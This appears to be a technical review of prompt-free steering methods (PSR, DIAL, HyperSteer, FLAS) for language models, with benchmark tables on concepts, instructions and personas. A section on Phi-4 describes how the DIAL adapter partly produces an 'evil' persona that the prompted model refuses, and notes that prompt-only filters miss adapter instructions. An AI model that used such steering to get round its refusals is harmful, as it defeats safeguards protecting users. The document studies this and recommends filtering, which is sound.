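AxBench extends this to 500 concepts. Heyman and Vandeputte fitted a separate intervention for each concept on 72 examples and tested it on five. A stronger language model had written the replies, not the Gemma model they were steering. The activation objective still compared the student with a prompted Gemma, but on text that Gemma might never have produced. The likelihood objective trained the student to imitate the stronger model's writing.

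The all-layer PSR fitted to activations scored 0.871 on Gemma 2 2B, against 0.731 for prompting, and 1.120 on Gemma 2 9B, against 1.075. Each reply's score is the harmonic mean of three ratings from 0 to 2, which gives most weight to the lowest rating. The average ratings show what lies behind the improvement:

| Rating | Gemma 2 2B: prompt / PSR | Gemma 2 9B: prompt / PSR |
|---|---|---|
| Expresses the concept | 0.719 / 1.064 | 1.055 / 1.202 |
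| Answers the request | 1.760 / 1.427 | 1.858 / 1.743 |
| Reads fluently | 1.072 / 1.042 | 1.132 / 1.096 |

On the 2B model, the student scored about 0.35 points higher than its teacher for expressing the concept but about 0.33 points lower for answering the request. These differences partly offset each other, so its overall score was only 0.14 points higher. The divergence is silent for anyone who sees only the overall score. A user who asks for a recipe may get more about the Golden Gate Bridge and less about cooking than the prompt would have given.

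Varying the strength by token did not always help on AxBench. When one layer of the 9B model was steered using the activation objective, the constant vector scored 0.903 and PSR scored 0.900.

### The same interventions in other languages

In a later independent evaluation, *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether individual PSR interventions transfer. They fitted one for each of 50 concepts, using the same generated instruction as the prompted baseline. They then compared 20 questions per concept in English with the same questions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table gives changes from the plain model in the same language, on the 0–2 scales, for the all-layer PSR. Each pair gives the English result first, then the average for the other four languages.

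| Model and measure | Prompt: English / others | PSR: English / others |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, concept gained | 0.957 / 1.029 | 1.312 / 1.339 |
| Gemma 2 2B, relevance lost | 0.111 / 0.197 | 0.484 / 0.585 |
| Gemma 2 9B, concept gained | 1.084 / 1.083 | 1.410 / 1.420 |
| Gemma 2 9B, relevance lost | 0.038 / 0.079 | 0.198 / 0.270 |

On average, PSR differed from the prompt about as much in the four new languages as in English. On the 2B model, PSR reduced relevance by 0.388 points more than the prompt did in the new languages, but the gap was already 0.373 in English. The change of language added only 0.015, so little of the gap reflects a failure to generalise. On the 9B model, the gap grew from 0.160 in English to 0.191 in the new languages.

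The steering strength may explain much of that departure. Yang and colleagues chose the strengths with the best overall score in English, 2 for the smaller model and 2.5 for the larger one. During fitting, PSR matches prompted activations at strengths of up to 1, so the students in this comparison were steered well beyond the fitted range. A strength of 1 might have kept them closer to the prompt but given a lower score.

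The amount of fitting data also affected whether PSR exceeded the prompt. With all 144 labelled examples per concept, PSR improved the plain 2B model's overall score in English by 0.947, compared with 0.844 for prompting. In a separate test with 24 examples, PSR improved the score by 0.628, compared with 0.785 for prompting. The same reversal occurred with the larger model. The two tests sampled replies differently, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it suggests that PSR may be weaker than the prompt when a developer has only a few examples.

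### Unrelated tasks, and the shifts left out

Yang and colleagues also left the concept interventions on while the models did unrelated tasks, such as mathematics, multiple-choice questions and tests of social bias. They combined eleven measures, including relevance and fluency, into one side-effect score. At the chosen strengths, the all-layer PSR worsened these measures by an average of 11% of their range on the 2B model and 12% on the 9B model. Any steering method in the study that expressed concepts more strongly than the prompt also caused more side effects.

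That result depends little on how one weights the measures. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights, and in more than 99.8% of the draws for each model, no other method beat the prompt on both concept expression and side effects. The extra concept expression therefore does come with spillover onto other tasks.

Heyman and Vandeputte's experiments all use single requests, with no earlier turns of conversation. In their summary for general readers, they say they want an alternative to prompts because malicious users can hijack prompts and models can stop following them in long conversations. Neither their main experiments nor their appendices test whether PSR does better in those situations. Yang and colleagues included harmful requests to check whether steering towards an unrelated concept made the model less safe, but they didn't have a user try to talk the model out of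 expressing the concept.

Both studies also fitted each intervention to a single instruction or concept. A company's system prompt might combine the rule against investment advice with a tone of voice, a reply format and several exceptions. Heyman and Vandeputte say PSR targets single instructions and isn't yet a drop-in replacement for prompting.

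## DIAL: one adapter for instructions it was not trained on

PSR requires fitting a new intervention for each new rule. *DIAL*, from October 2026, instead uses one adapter (a small trainable network attached to a frozen model) that reads the instruction's text. The same adapter can then be used for instructions it was not trained on, but it has to generalise to new instructions as well as new questions.

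### A teacher with adjustable strength

The name stands for Distilled Instruction-Adherence Levels. The teacher comes from classifier-free guidance, a technique that image generators use to strengthen the effect of a text prompt. The model computes its next-token probabilities with the instruction in its context and again without it, then combines them at a level $\alpha$:

$$p_\alpha(v) \propto p_{\text{base}}(v)^{1-\alpha}\; p_{\text{prompt}}(v)^{\alpha}$$

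At $\alpha = 1$ the first factor disappears, which leaves the ordinary prompted model. Lower levels weaken the instruction and higher ones exaggerate it.

Suppose the plain model gives "cannot" and "suggest" a probability of 0.5 each after the word "I", while the prompted model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The prompt has raised the odds of "cannot" from 1:1 to 9:1. At level 0.5 the odds are 3:1, and at level 2 they are 81:1. A student that copied the level-2 teacher perfectly would therefore refuse more often than the prompted model, so only results at level 1 measure how well the adapter copies a prompt.

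An operator could use this teacher directly, but it needs two passes through the model for every token. In one serving system, Gemma 2 9B generated output at 41–86% of the plain model's speed with the teacher, depending on how many requests ran at once, and at 96–99% with the adapter.

### Training on the student's own text

For each pair of an instruction and a request, the researchers sample 24 levels between 0.5 and 2, as often below 1 as above it. They then train the adapter as follows:

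1. The model writes a reply with the adapter attached. The adapter receives the instruction and the level, while the model's context contains only the request.
2. The plain model reads that reply with the instruction in its context and again without it, and the formula combines the two sets of probabilities.
3. The training program measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between teacher and student at each token and averages it over the reply.
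4. It adjusts the adapter to reduce that average and leaves the model's weights alone.

A small penalty also discourages large edits. The method needs only the text of instructions and requests, without example replies or a judge, so it is easy to add a new kind of instruction to the training data.

### How the adapter sets each edit

The adapter works in a single layer, about halfway through the model. In Gemma 2 9B, it has 20.6 million trainable parameters. Before the reply begins, the frozen model processes the instruction separately, and the adapter stores that layer's activations for the instruction's tokens.

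At each token of the request and the reply, the current activation $h_t$ attends to the stored instruction and to the 16 most recent edited activations. From the result, the adapter computes a direction $u_t$ of length one, a threshold $\tau_t$, and a number $\lambda_t$ between 0 and 1. It moves the activation along $u_t$ just far enough to reach the threshold, or not at all if the activation is already past it:

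$$h_t^P = h_t + \max(0,\; \tau_t - u_t \cdot h_t)\, u_t$$

It then adjusts the length of the result:

$$h'_t = \left[\lambda_t + (1-\lambda_t)\,\frac{\lVert h_t\rVert}{\lVert h_t^P\rVert}\right] h_t^P$$

For an activation of $(3,4)$, a direction of $(1,0)$ and a threshold of 5, the first step gives $(5,4)$. With $\lambda_t = 1$, this is the final edit. With $\lambda_t = 0$, the adapter shrinks the result back to the original length of 5, giving about $(3.9, 3.1)$, so the edit only rotates the activation. In Gemma 2 9B, $\lambda_t$ was about 0.02 after training, which makes the edit close to a pure rotation. The level affects the threshold and $\lambda_t$, but not the direction.

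PSR also uses the current activation to set the size of its shift, but it shifts every token along one fixed direction per layer. DIAL can use a different direction at each token, which removes one source of underfitting. It still edits only one layer, whereas the later layers of a prompted model can attend to the instruction's tokens again.

### Scores on AxBench

For AxBench, the researchers trained an adapter on 14,880 concept descriptions and tested it on two sets of concepts. The table gives overall scores on Gemma 2 9B, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

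| Method | 500 concepts | 100 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 1.049 | 1.060 |
| DIAL, level 1 | 0.757 | 0.765 |
| DIAL, level 2 | 1.059 | 1.036 |
| DIAL's teacher, level 1 | not given | 0.908 |
| DIAL's teacher, level 2 | not given | 1.115 |

The "Held-In" and "Held-Out" column labels in *DIAL* apply to FLAS, a rival adapter that trained on nearly all of the 500 concepts. The researchers removed both sets of concepts, along with near-duplicates, from DIAL's own training data, and 20 concepts appear in both sets. The close results in the two columns, 0.757 and 0.765, therefore don't show that DIAL handles new concepts as well as familiar ones.

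GPT-4o-mini wrote the prompts in the first row individually for each concept, whereas DIAL learned from a teacher that used four general templates. One of these adapts the *AxBench* (2025) template for writing a concept into a reply, adding requests for a correct answer and fluent sentences. On the 100 concepts, DIAL at level 1 scores 0.295 lower than the individually written prompts. About half of that gap, 0.152, is the difference between those prompts and the teacher's templates, and the remaining 0.143 is how far DIAL falls short of its teacher.

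Raising the level doesn't repair the copy. The researchers also scored replies on the 100 concepts by the median of three judges, which gave higher scores throughout:

| Method | Expresses the concept | Answers the request | Reads fluently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, level 1 | 1.134 | 1.957 | 1.577 |
| DIAL, level 1 | 0.926 | 1.966 | 1.467 |
| DIAL, level 1.25 | 1.147 | 1.945 | 1.411 |

At level 1.25, DIAL expresses the concept about as strongly as its teacher does at level 1, but less fluently. It is also less fluent than the individually written prompts when it expresses the concept equally strongly. At level 1.5 it matches their concept score of 1.29, but its overall score is 1.20 against their 1.31. Even at level 2, DIAL scores only 1.24 overall under these judges, so its near tie with prompting in the first table depends partly on the choice of judge.

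### Is the shortfall underfitting?

Comparing DIAL with its teacher on concepts from the training data would settle this, but the published scores don't include that comparison. The researchers suspect that the adapter lacks capacity, because the prompt acts in every layer and the adapter in only one. They tested this on Gemma 2 2B at level 2. Editing four layers instead of one raised the score on the 500 concepts slightly, by 0.057, and editing eight brought no further gain. The loss on the training data barely changed, from 0.0481 with one layer to 0.0462 with eight.

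Other experiments on the 9B model make some rival explanations less likely. A second and third pass through the training data did not consistently improve the adapter, so its training had not stopped too early. Learning many levels at once doesn't seem to have weakened level 1, because an adapter trained only at that level scored 1.036 on the 100 concepts, while the standard adapter scored 1.135.

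A shortage of training concepts would point to a failure to generalise. With the amount of computation held equal, adapters trained on different numbers of concepts scored as follows at level 1 on the 100 test concepts:

| Training concepts | Score |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.790 |
| 1,000 | 1.023 |
| 4,000 | 0.973 |
| 14,880 | 1.102 |

A hundred training concepts were clearly too few. Beyond a thousand, the scores differ only slightly, and chance could explain much of the difference. Repeating the standard training with three random seeds gave scores with a standard deviation of 0.065 under a similar panel of judges. If DIAL were failing mainly because the test concepts were new, training on fifteen times as many concepts should have helped more.

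In training, the teacher follows one of four templates chosen at random, but the adapter receives only the concept. This adds a mismatch that no adapter of this design could remove. The teacher scored 1.303 for expressing concepts with one template and 0.784 with another. Training can only fit the adapter to a compromise between the templates, so its average can be about right while individual replies differ from the teacher's. Underfitting is the best explanation of the shortfall on this evidence, though some of the shortfall may still come from the concepts being new.

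### Two adapters with a real test of new concepts

Two earlier adapters do have scores on both trained and untrained concepts. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trained a copy of the model, with its later layers removed, to read a description of a concept and output a steering vector. The best version also reads the model's activations on the user's request. The model then adds the vector to its activations at every token.

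FLAS, which Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) present in *Beyond Steering Vector*, moves each activation in several small steps. A trained network $v$ computes a direction from the current activation, the time elapsed and the concept $c$. With $N$ steps and a total time $T$, each step is

$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \frac{T}{N}\; v\!\left(h_k, \frac{kT}{N}, c\right)$$

The network recalculates the direction after every step, and a larger $T$ gives stronger steering. On new concepts in Gemma 2 2B, FLAS scored 1.015 with three steps and 0.837 with one.

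Both groups trained on replies that GPT-4o-mini wrote to express the concepts, not on the output of a prompted Gemma. Their results show whether an adapter that reads text can handle new concepts, but not how closely it copies a prompt. In the table below, the HyperSteer scores come from Sun and colleagues, and the FLAS scores come from a rerun by the DIAL researchers.

| Adapter and model | Trained concepts: adapter / prompt | Untrained concepts: adapter / prompt |
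|---|---|---|
| HyperSteer, Gemma 2 2B | 0.742 / 0.731 | 0.608 / 0.762 |
| HyperSteer, Gemma 2 9B | 1.091 / 1.075 | 0.934 / 1.091 |
| FLAS, Gemma 2 2B | 0.887 / 0.700 | 0.830 / 0.697 |
| FLAS, Gemma 2 9B | 0.997 / 1.049 | 0.987 / 1.060 |

In both models, HyperSteer matched prompting on the concepts it was trained on but scored about 0.15 below it on new ones. This is a failure to generalise to new concepts, since the prompt's score rose slightly on them and the test requests were new for both sets of concepts. FLAS lost much less. Jin and colleagues report similarly small drops in their own tests, from 1.025 to 1.015 on the 2B model and from 1.185 to 1.113 on the 9B model.

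The two adapters' scores on untrained concepts aren't directly comparable, because Sun and colleagues used 500 concepts and Jin and colleagues used a different set of 100. The same problem affects Jin and colleagues' report that FLAS beat prompting on new concepts in the 9B model, 1.113 to 1.091, because they took the prompting score from the HyperSteer results, which used other concepts. When the DIAL researchers ran both methods on the same 100 concepts, FLAS scored below prompting. They also limited replies to 128 tokens, half the length Jin and colleagues allowed, which may account for part of the change.

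Training on more concepts improved both adapters' performance on new ones. In the 2B model, FLAS overtook the prompting score its developers compared it with at between 1,900 and 5,500 training concepts. Jin and colleagues also added a penalty that pushes the directions for different concepts apart. Without it, the score on new concepts fell from 1.015 to 0.932.

### From concepts to checkable instructions

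To cover requirements stricter than working a concept into a reply, the DIAL researchers built a training set of 98,625 instructions, which includes the concepts as well as personas, formats, word limits and combinations of rules. They call the adapter trained on it DIAL-IF. A smaller version for Gemma 2 9B, DIAL-IF-Lite, has 4.08 million parameters instead of 20.6 million.

DIAL-IF can closely match a prompted reply in individual examples. When asked how vaccines work, Gemma 2 9B wrote 227 words without an instruction and 40 words when told to "Keep it short." When only DIAL-IF received that instruction, at level 1, the model also wrote 40 words, and the opening matched the prompted reply word for word apart from a line break. The researchers chose their examples to illustrate the method, so this one shows that close copying is possible but not how often it happens.

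Another test paired the instruction "Do not give investment advice" with a user asking whether to put savings into a stock. DIAL-IF declined at every level, but Gemma also declined with no instruction, so the example can't show whether the adapter copied anything.

The systematic tests use IFEval and a similar benchmark, IFBench. The researchers removed the instruction from the prompt and gave it only to the adapter. All 25 of IFEval's instruction types appear in the training data, although they deleted texts that matched the test instructions. They kept 219 IFBench prompts whose instruction types had no close counterpart in training.

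Raw accuracy is hard to compare between the two benchmarks, because prompting itself works much less well on IFBench. A fairer measure is the share of the prompt's gain that the adapter recovers. If $N$ is the accuracy with no instruction, $P$ the accuracy with the prompt and $A$ the accuracy with only the adapter,

$$\text{share} = \frac{A - N}{P - N}$$

On IFEval, for example, Qwen2.5-7B scores 9.2% with no instruction, 72.3% with the prompt and 47.5% with the small adapter. The share is 38.3/63.1, or 61%. The figures for DIAL-IF-Lite are:

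| Model | IFEval: none / adapter / prompt | Share | IFBench: none / adapter / prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.6 / 49.0 / 72.8 | 62% | 7.8 / 17.4 / 19.2 | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.2 / 47.5 / 72.3 | 61% | 10.0 / 22.8 / 37.4 | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8 / 45.1 / 73.6 | 55% | 8.2 / 13.7 / 24.2 | 34% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.0 / 43.4 / 61.7 | 65% | 9.6 / 11.0 / 18.7 | 15% |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 9.8 / 54.5 / 83.4 | 61% | 9.1 / 24.2 / 46.1 | 41% |

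The adapter recovered between 55% and 65% of the prompt's gain in every model on the instruction types it was trained on. On the new types in IFBench, that share fell in four of the five models, including a drop of 50 percentage points in Phi-4. The shortfall on familiar types looks like underfitting, and the further drop on new types like a failure to generalise.

Gemma is the exception, but its IFBench figure rests on few prompts. It got only 25 more of the 219 prompts right with prompting than with no instruction, and 21 more with the adapter. Phi-4's low share is just as uncertain, since the adapter gained 3 prompts and prompting gained 20. The drops in Qwen, Llama and LFM are stronger evidence because prompting gained more in those models.

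The comparison also involves differences other than instruction type. The training requests included 376 of IFEval's 541 questions with their instructions removed, so some of the adapter's success on IFEval may reflect familiar requests. These adapter scores are also for level 2, where the teacher is stronger than the prompted model, so even a perfect student would imitate that teacher rather than the prompted model. At level 1, the full adapter recovered 55% of the prompt's gain on IFEval in Gemma, 62% in Qwen and 45% in Phi-4.

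Like the accuracies behind it, the share doesn't show whether the adapter passes the same prompts as the prompted model.

### Adding the adapter to the prompt

An operator can also keep the instruction in the prompt and use the adapter to reinforce it. This shows whether the adapter's edits push the model in the same direction as the prompt, although the adapter is no longer copying the prompt. If the two effects matched exactly, adding the adapter at level 1 to a prompted model would produce the level-2 teacher.

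On familiar types, reinforcement mostly worked. With the full adapter at level 0.5, the percentage of IFEval instructions followed rose in five of six models and fell by 0.2 points in Qwen. On IFBench, the same setting lowered the percentage in all six:

| Model | Prompt only | Prompt and adapter, level 0.5 | Prompt and adapter, level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 20.6 | 20.2 | 23.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.1 | 32.5 | 38.9 |
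| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.4 | 19.4 | 24.6 |
| Phi-4-14B | 19.0 | 18.7 | 23.4 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 46.0 | 41.3 | 41.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 17.1 | 15.9 | 17.5 |

At level 1, four models did better than with the prompt alone, though only Gemma and Phi-4 improved by more than a percentage point. Oddly, the weaker setting did more harm, and with 252 instructions in the test, the smallest differences are a single instruction. Still, an adapter that had learned to read any instruction should not lower Qwen's and Llama's scores by about 6 points while the instruction is still in the prompt. *DIAL* reports the guided teacher's scores on IFEval but not on IFBench, so part of the problem may be that exaggerating these instructions doesn't help the teacher either.

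### Capital letters yes, Swahili no

The averages hide large differences between kinds of instruction. These are the percentages of IFEval instructions that Gemma 2 9B followed, using the full adapter without the instruction in the prompt:

| Instruction | Prompt | Adapter, level 1 | Adapter, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter case | 71.9 | 76.4 | 85.4 |
| Length | 62.6 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| Format, such as JSON | 89.8 | 70.1 | 73.9 |
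| No commas | 90.9 | 50.0 | 87.9 |
| Include or avoid certain words | 77.9 | 36.8 | 46.0 |
| Language of the reply | 93.5 | 16.1 | 12.9 |
| Exact words at a set position | 89.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| All instructions | 80.2 | 55.0 | 64.4 |

The adapter is slightly better than the prompt on letter case but nearly useless for choosing a language, although the bottom row alone could suggest that it is moderately worse at everything. A company that tested the adapter on formatting rules and then relied on it to answer customers in French would get mostly replies in the wrong language.

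The training data had at least 340 instructions of every type, so these gaps can't come from types missing from it. Raising the level reveals two kinds of underfitting. For commas, accuracy rose from 50.0% at level 1 to 87.9% at level 2, so the adapter had learned a suitable edit but applied it too weakly. For language and exact positions, a higher level brought no improvement, which suggests that the adapter had not learned a suitable edit at all. When the instruction was to tell a joke entirely in Swahili, the adapter produced an English joke at level 1 and an empty reply at level 2.

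Exact wording is probably hard because the adapter has to produce each required word at the right moment by editing a single layer. A prompted model can copy the phrase from its context. The adapter does attend to every token of the instruction, and compressing the instruction into a single vector worked worse. But it retains only the last 16 tokens of the reply, so it has little information about whether the reply is near its end.

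The failure on language is harder to explain, because a choice of language affects the whole reply, as letter case does. But capital letters may need much the same edit whatever the request, while each language needs its own. The training method may also make language hard to learn. A prompted model's choice of language is settled in the first word or two. If the student's reply has already begun in English, the teacher, given that text, may well continue in English too, and then the remaining tokens provide no training signal for switching. The Jensen–Shannon divergence can't exceed about 0.69 at any token, so in a 100-token reply even total disagreement at the first token adds less than 0.007 to the average loss, which was about 0.06 in the researchers' training runs on concepts. With letter case, the teacher can switch to capitals at any word, so every word can provide a training signal.

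The researchers didn't test this explanation. Ministral-8B followed 48.4% of the language instructions with the adapter at level 1, so the failure isn't inevitable. Training partly on replies written by the prompted teacher would test the explanation directly, because those replies begin in the right language.

A tiny departure from the teacher is probably enough to explain the adapter's advantage on letter case, because a single slip makes the whole reply fail. If the chance of a slip is 0.3% per word, a 100-word reply passes 74% of the time, and if it is 0.2%, the reply passes 82% of the time. Two models' pass rates can therefore differ by several points even when their probabilities are almost identical at every word. *DIAL* doesn't report token-by-token divergence on these instructions, which would show whether that happened here.

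## Unseen personas and a change of sampling in DIAL

On IFEval, DIAL almost completely failed to change the language of the reply, which its overall score obscured. Its persona results obscure more, including that one prompted model refuses to adopt a persona that the adapter partly produces.

### Seven personas kept out of training

*DIAL* tests DIAL-IF, the adapter trained on general instructions, on seven personas absent from its training data: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, apathetic, humorous, impolite and optimistic. They come from Persona Vectors, the framework that Heyman and Vandeputte also used. The training data included 584 other personas, most of them built from lists of personality adjectives, and the researchers removed any close in meaning to the seven.

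The same six models as on IFBench answered 20 questions per persona, ten times each, or four times for Llama-3.1-8B. Three language models rated every reply from 0 to 100 for the persona and for coherence, and each score is the median of their ratings. The prompted model received the persona's description just before the question, as the adapter's teacher had during training, so an adapter that imitated its teacher exactly would get the same scores at level 1. Each pair below gives the prompted model's score, then the adapter's at level 1.

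| Persona | Gemma | Qwen | Llama | Phi-4 | LFM | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 99.5 / 82.7 | 90.9 / 87.8 | 99.7 / 10.4 | 0.0 / 3.4 | 98.0 / 62.7 | 97.7 / 19.8 |
| Sycophantic | 93.8 / 85.0 | 70.8 / 54.8 | 94.1 / 33.3 | 84.0 / 41.0 | 86.6 / 58.7 | 90.1 / 35.9 |
| Hallucinating | 96.4 / 80.4 | 79.3 / 18.6 | 98.9 / 29.0 | 81.0 / 24.4 | 94.6 / 76.2 | 93.7 / 69.9 |
| Apathetic | 87.0 / 24.9 | 69.6 / 58.0 | 80.4 / 8.3 | 53.6 / 13.7 | 73.2 / 33.6 | 76.4 / 8.2 |
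| Humorous | 95.2 / 95.8 | 92.8 / 95.0 | 95.9 / 91.8 | 96.3 / 97.0 | 96.1 / 95.1 | 91.9 / 93.8 |
| Impolite | 78.6 / 64.2 | 39.0 / 39.5 | 75.2 / 0.7 | 42.0 / 49.0 | 73.8 / 31.7 | 61.8 / 16.0 |
| Optimistic | 97.6 / 97.3 | 96.0 / 97.0 | 99.2 / 94.0 | 97.7 / 97.2 | 99.8 / 99.3 | 96.7 / 94.4 |
| Mean | 92.6 / 75.8 | 76.9 / 64.4 | 91.9 / 38.2 | 64.9 / 46.5 | 88.9 / 65.3 | 86.9 / 48.3 |
| Coherence | 84.2 / 85.9 | 89.2 / 86.7 | 86.4 / 86.2 | 91.5 / 90.4 | 68.4 / 74.0 | 78.2 / 81.5 |

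Humour transferred almost perfectly. The six models scored below 3 on humour without any instruction and above 90 with the adapter, within about four points of their scores with the prompt. The match on optimism is less impressive because the models already scored between 68 and 78 without instruction.

Results for the other personas vary widely. On Llama, the adapter's mean score is 38.2, which is under half strength, but it expresses humour and optimism fully and rudeness hardly at all. On Qwen, the mean is only 12.5 points below the prompt's, and more than two-thirds of that gap comes from the hallucinating persona. The plain model scores 13.2 for hallucination and the adapter scores 18.6, so the adapter recovers only about 8% of what the prompt adds.

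Some of the smaller gaps between the prompt and the adapter may not mean much. Moving the description from the user's message to the system prompt lowered LFM's hallucination score by 22.5 points, more than the 18.4 points lost by replacing the prompt with the adapter. On Qwen, the same move lowered the score by only 3.2 points, while replacing the prompt with the adapter lowered it by 60.7.

### When the averages agree

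Raising the level can bring the adapter's average score closer to the prompt's without making the adapter a better imitation. At level 1.5, the adapter averages 78.2 on Qwen, close to the prompt's 76.9. But it scores 47.4 points lower than the prompt for hallucination and 29.1 points higher for impoliteness. The absolute difference per persona averages 14.8 points, though the means differ by only 1.3.

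On Ministral at level 2, the mean persona scores are closer still, at 86.7 for the adapter and 86.9 for the prompt. The damage there is mainly to coherence, which is 44.7 with the adapter and 78.2 with the prompt. An operator who tuned the level by persona score alone would get much worse text.

Coherence has to be read together with the persona score, because adopting a persona usually makes a reply less coherent. Llama's coherence is 96.3 with no instruction and falls by about 10 points with either the prompt or the adapter, but the prompt raises the mean persona score by 76 points and the adapter raises it by 23.

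### Too weak, or never learned?

*DIAL* does not report scores for personas from the training data, so it does not show directly whether the adapter fails because the test personas are new. Results at higher levels give some evidence, as they did on IFEval. Apathy on Gemma rises from 24.9 at level 1 to 75.7 at level 2, so the edit at level 1 was only too weak, whereas sycophancy on Llama rises only from 33.3 to 33.9.

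Heyman and Vandeputte's results suggest that DIAL's low scores on Llama aren't caused by editing only one layer. Their one-layer PSR, fitted to each trait separately, averaged 74.7 on Llama over evil, sycophancy and hallucination, with the same coherence as the prompt. DIAL's adapter averages 24.2 on the same three traits at level 1, also with about the same coherence as the prompt. The judges and prompts differed, but probably not by enough to explain a gap of 50 points. A better one-layer edit evidently exists, but DIAL's adapter fails to produce it from a description it hasn't seen. The adapter may have failed to generalise, or it may have learned personas poorly on Llama in general. Testing it on a few of the 584 training personas would help to decide between these explanations.

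### A persona the prompted model refuses

Phi-4 refuses to adopt the evil persona when prompted and scores 0.0, whether the description is in the system prompt or the user's message. With the adapter alone, it scores 3.4 at level 1, 13.4 at level 1.5 and 24.4 at level 2.

Here the adapter scores low because the student does something its teacher refuses to do, whereas every other low score in the table means that the student does too little of what its teacher does. This isn't spillover onto an unrelated question, because the operator asked for the persona. The adapter failed to copy the refusal, which is part of how the prompted model responds to that instruction.

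The averages make this failure look like an improvement. The 3.4 points slightly narrow the gap between the adapter's mean and the prompt's, and at level 2 the evil persona adds about 3.5 points to a mean of 80.8, already well above the prompt's 64.9. Scores for each persona reveal the failure only if the tester treats the teacher's zero as the target. Even then, a mean of 24.4 could come from extremely evil replies to a quarter of the questions or from slightly evil replies to all of them. Counting refusals and reporting the scores of individual replies would distinguish these cases.

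At level 2, the target goes beyond the prompt. This explains much of the 24.4-point result, since 21 of those points appear only above level 1. It can't explain the other 3.4 points, which appear at level 1, where the target is the prompted model itself.

Even a perfect student might not become more evil at level 2 either. The teacher exaggerates whatever the prompt changes, and here the prompt mainly produces refusals. Suppose the plain model begins its reply with a refusal 1% of the time and the prompted model does so 99% of the time. The prompt then raises the odds of refusing from 1:99 to 99:1, and the level-2 teacher raises them further, to about 970,000:1. A higher level could still encourage the persona once the student had begun a reply in character, because the teacher scores the student's own text and might also stay in character. *DIAL*'s persona tables don't include the teacher's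 score for evil at level 2, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The refusal seems to depend on the instruction being in Phi-4's context. With the description back in the prompt and the adapter still on, the evil score never exceeded 0.4, even at level 2. The adapter alone alters the model's activations without putting a request to be evil in the prompt.

The training data may have made the problem worse. To keep the test fair, the researchers removed personas similar to evil, which Phi-4 would have been most likely to refuse. The adapter would then have had many examples of adopting a persona and few of declining one. Training the adapter with some malicious personas would test this explanation.

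*DIAL* acknowledges that steering can partly bypass refusals, and that a filter inspecting only the prompt would miss an instruction given to the adapter. It recommends both checking the instruction's text and filtering the output.

### Fluent replies from 64 tokens, gibberish from the full vocabulary

The Llama scores above come from replies sampled from only the 64 most likely tokens at each step. The researchers adopted this limit for every Llama method after many of the adapter's replies degenerated under ordinary sampling, where any token in the vocabulary can occur.

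They counted a reply as degenerate if some stretch of 40 words had fewer than 12% function words, such as "the" and "of", and no more than two sentence or list markers. With sampling from the full vocabulary at temperature 1, the results were:

| Llama-3.1-8B with | Degenerate replies (%) | Replies reaching 1,000 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Prompt | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| Teacher, level 1 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
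| Teacher, level 2 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Adapter, level 1 | 41.6 | 36.1 |
| Adapter, level 2 | 42.0 | 35.7 |
| Prompt and adapter, level 1 | 26.8 | 15.2 |

Sampling from only the top 64 tokens reduced every figure in the first column to zero. A company that tested the adapter with that limit would measure coherence within 0.2 points of the prompt's. If the company then sampled from the full vocabulary in its live system, about two in five replies would contain gibberish. Steering strength doesn't explain the gibberish, since the adapter does equally badly at both levels and the level-2 teacher produces almost no degenerate replies.

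### Probability that the training loss didn't track

The researchers suggest that the training loss may be responsible. At each position, it compared teacher and student only on the tokens that the plain model, the prompted model or the student ranked in its top 64, which is at most 192 tokens from a vocabulary of roughly 128,000. It also rescaled those tokens' probabilities to add up to 1, which removed any information about how much probability lay in the tail outside the set.

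If the teacher gives the tail a probability of 0.1% at each step and the student gives it 0.5%, the loss is still zero as long as the two agree on the relative probabilities of the compared tokens. But in a 300-token reply, the chance of drawing at least one tail token is 26% for the teacher and 78% for the student.

A KL divergence over the full vocabulary would reflect this difference, but in this example it is only 0.0024 per token, which is easy to overlook in an average. Reporting the total probability outside the top 64 tokens separately for teacher and student would show a fivefold gap. A teacher-forced comparison could measure these totals, but it would not show how badly the student's writing deteriorates after a stray token.

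Other work on distillation supports part of this explanation. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, prove that when the teacher alone chooses the compared tokens, a rescaled loss provides no training signal for the total tail probability. They trained a smaller Llama model to imitate Llama-3.1-8B on 256 tokens at a time. The gap between the two models' tail probabilities grew from 0.028 to 0.057, but it shrank slightly when the loss covered the whole vocabulary.

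*Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) had argued the opposite, that rescaling removes any incentive to move probability into the tail. Khanbayov and Kurban accept that, with rescaling, a student can't lower the loss that way, but rescaling doesn't bring back probability that has drifted there for other reasons.

DIAL's loss has some protection, because it counts any tail token that becomes likely enough to enter the student's own top 64. In Khanbayov and Kurban's one test of a set that included the student's top tokens, the drift was 0.200, compared with 0.327 for a set determined by the teacher. Many tokens that are each too unlikely to enter the top 64 could still add up to a substantial probability.

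Huang and Wei (2026), in *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation*, found a similar drift when students trained on text they generated themselves, as DIAL's do. With 16 tokens per comparison, the student's tail probability rose in all three model pairs. As a student drew more unlikely tokens, it also reached text on which the teacher was less certain, which probably made the teacher's guidance less useful. They fixed the problem by adding one category to the loss to cover the whole tail. This raised the accuracy of a Llama-3.1-8B student on a set of maths problems from 31.3% to 50.8%.

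### Why only Llama?

The other five models were trained with the same kind of loss as Llama, yet at most 0.1% of their replies degenerated under full-vocabulary sampling. The loss therefore allows the tail to grow without guaranteeing that it will. One of the five, Qwen2.5-7B, was also a student in Huang and Wei's experiments, where its tail probability did rise. But their teacher was a different model from the student, whereas DIAL's teacher is the same model with a prompt added, so DIAL's student starts much closer to its teacher. Huang and Wei also compared fewer tokens, chosen using the teacher alone.

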